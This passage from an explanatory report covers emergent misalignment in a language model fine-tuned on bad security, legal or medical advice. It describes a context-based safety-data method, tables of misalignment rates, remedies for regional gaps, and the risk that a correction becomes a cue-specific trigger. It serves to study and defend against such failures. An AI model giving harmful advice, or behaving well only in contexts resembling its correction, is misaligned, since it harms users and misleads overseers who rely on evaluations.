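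The method uses a simple text-matching rule, so it works without labeling the data or knowing which subject is affected. Mai and Kaczér tested it by training Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, plus 20% as many safety examples. They then asked the model general questions preceded by a sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

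| Safety examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary ones | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them copies with no added context | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half of them copies with an everyday context | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half of them copies with a context from the training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating safety examples did not help, so the improvement came from the added contexts. Everyday contexts taken from unrelated conversations produced about three quarters of that improvement, so an overseer with only a rough idea of the affected region could still get much of the benefit.

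The method used no more examples or computing time than ordinary safety data. When Mai and Kaczér applied it to four harmless training tasks, accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy without safety data. However, the method requires training again on sentences that may contain personal details.

With ContextLift, the model still gave misaligned answers 98.6% of the time when asked directly for medical advice, the task it was trained on. The researchers wanted to leave that task unchanged because a company that offers fine-tuning cannot know in advance whether a customer's data are harmful. An overseer who knew the advice was bad would also have to remove or correct those training examples. The study covers only one model, and the method cannot remove a trigger that never appears in the training prompts, such as an unusual output format.

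### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on how well the overseer knows the region, how common it is and how much harm an error does. The table is a proposal based on the evidence above and the map's classifications.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on counterfactual pairs from the region | The gap is confirmed and common, and the developer can change the model | Side effects in other regions or on other cues |
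| Correct the output during use | A program can recognise the region from the input, and the size of the gap is known | The program misclassifies requests |
| Send cases to a person | The region is rare, the stakes are high, or there is not enough evidence | Reviewers may share the model's bias |
| Restrict use | Errors are serious and no reviewer can catch them reliably | Users lose help that was often good |

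Retraining is the only one of these that changes the model, but it rarely removes the whole gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, retrained a reward model on counterfactual pairs and reduced its conflicts with human judges without eliminating them. The joint training by Ma and colleagues suggests that the data should include both cases where the cue should count and cases where it should not. For the help service, that means including factual pairs in which length gets no credit and troubleshooting pairs in which the full answer is preferred.

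Correcting the output is quicker and easier to undo. For a reward model, the developer can replace the constant length penalty with one that depends on the request:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − b(x)n

where b(x) is positive for short factual questions, zero for explanations and negative for troubleshooting. This requires a program that recognises each kind of request, and the program will make mistakes. Suppose the developer corrects only factual questions, and the program recognises 90% of them but also flags 10% of explanations. Missed factual questions then contribute 0.3 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.9 points to the average absolute gap, and wrongly corrected explanations contribute 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5. With the 9 points from troubleshooting, the total is 11.4, compared with 9 for a perfect program and 18 with no correction. An imperfect program can therefore be good enough.

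Human review suits regions the map leaves blank, such as the refund requests for which the service had only 12 pairs. If these made up 2% of 10,000 requests a day, reviewers would have 200 cases to read. Their decisions would also supply some of the missing evidence about warrant, provided they judged the answers before seeing the model's scores. Review is also better than retraining when people disagree about the standard, because retraining would build one side's view into the model.

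Restricting use makes sense when a mistake would be serious and hard for a reviewer to notice. A hospital might stop using a triage model for patients whose symptoms fall in a region with a confirmed gap, while continuing to use it for others. The restriction should end when new tests support a different verdict. Meanwhile, the overseer should check what people do instead, because they may turn to a worse tool.

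### Whether a regional correction creates a new trigger

Correcting a model in one region might teach it to behave well only there. In the ContextLift experiments, a model trained on bad medical advice along with ordinary safety examples gave misaligned answers to 5.6% of general questions, but to 58.2% when the prompt mentioned a medical situation. The safety examples had worked mainly on prompts that resembled them.

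Corrections should still vary by region, because a sound model has to change its behaviour when the warrant for a cue changes. But the model may condition that change on the wrong property. If every corrected example in the help service is a question of fewer than ten words, the model may learn to ignore answer length whenever the prompt is short. It would then undervalue length on "Why do vaccines work?" and continue to overvalue it on a rambling question about the capital of Peru.

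The training data should therefore break the link between the region and its surface features, as ContextLift does by attaching the troublesome context to good answers. For the help service, that means including long factual questions and short requests for explanation. ContextLift provides some evidence that models can learn such boundaries. With it, the model still gave bad advice when asked for it but mostly stopped when a prompt only mentioned the subject. The remaining failures were concentrated on prompts whose context implied a request for advice, where the boundary is hardest to draw.

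An overseer can test which property the model has learned by varying the kind of request and its length separately. The table shows the reliance on answer length, in points, that we would expect under each possibility if the correction subtracts 30 points wherever it applies.

| Request | Model learned the kind of request | Model learned the length of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, short wording | 0 | 0 |
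| Factual, long wording | 0 | 30 |
| Explanation, short wording | 20 | −10 |
| Explanation, long wording | 20 | 20 |

The two possibilities differ only in the middle rows. If most factual questions in the test set are short and most requests for explanation are long, the overseer will have to write extra prompts for those rows before deciding that the correction worked.
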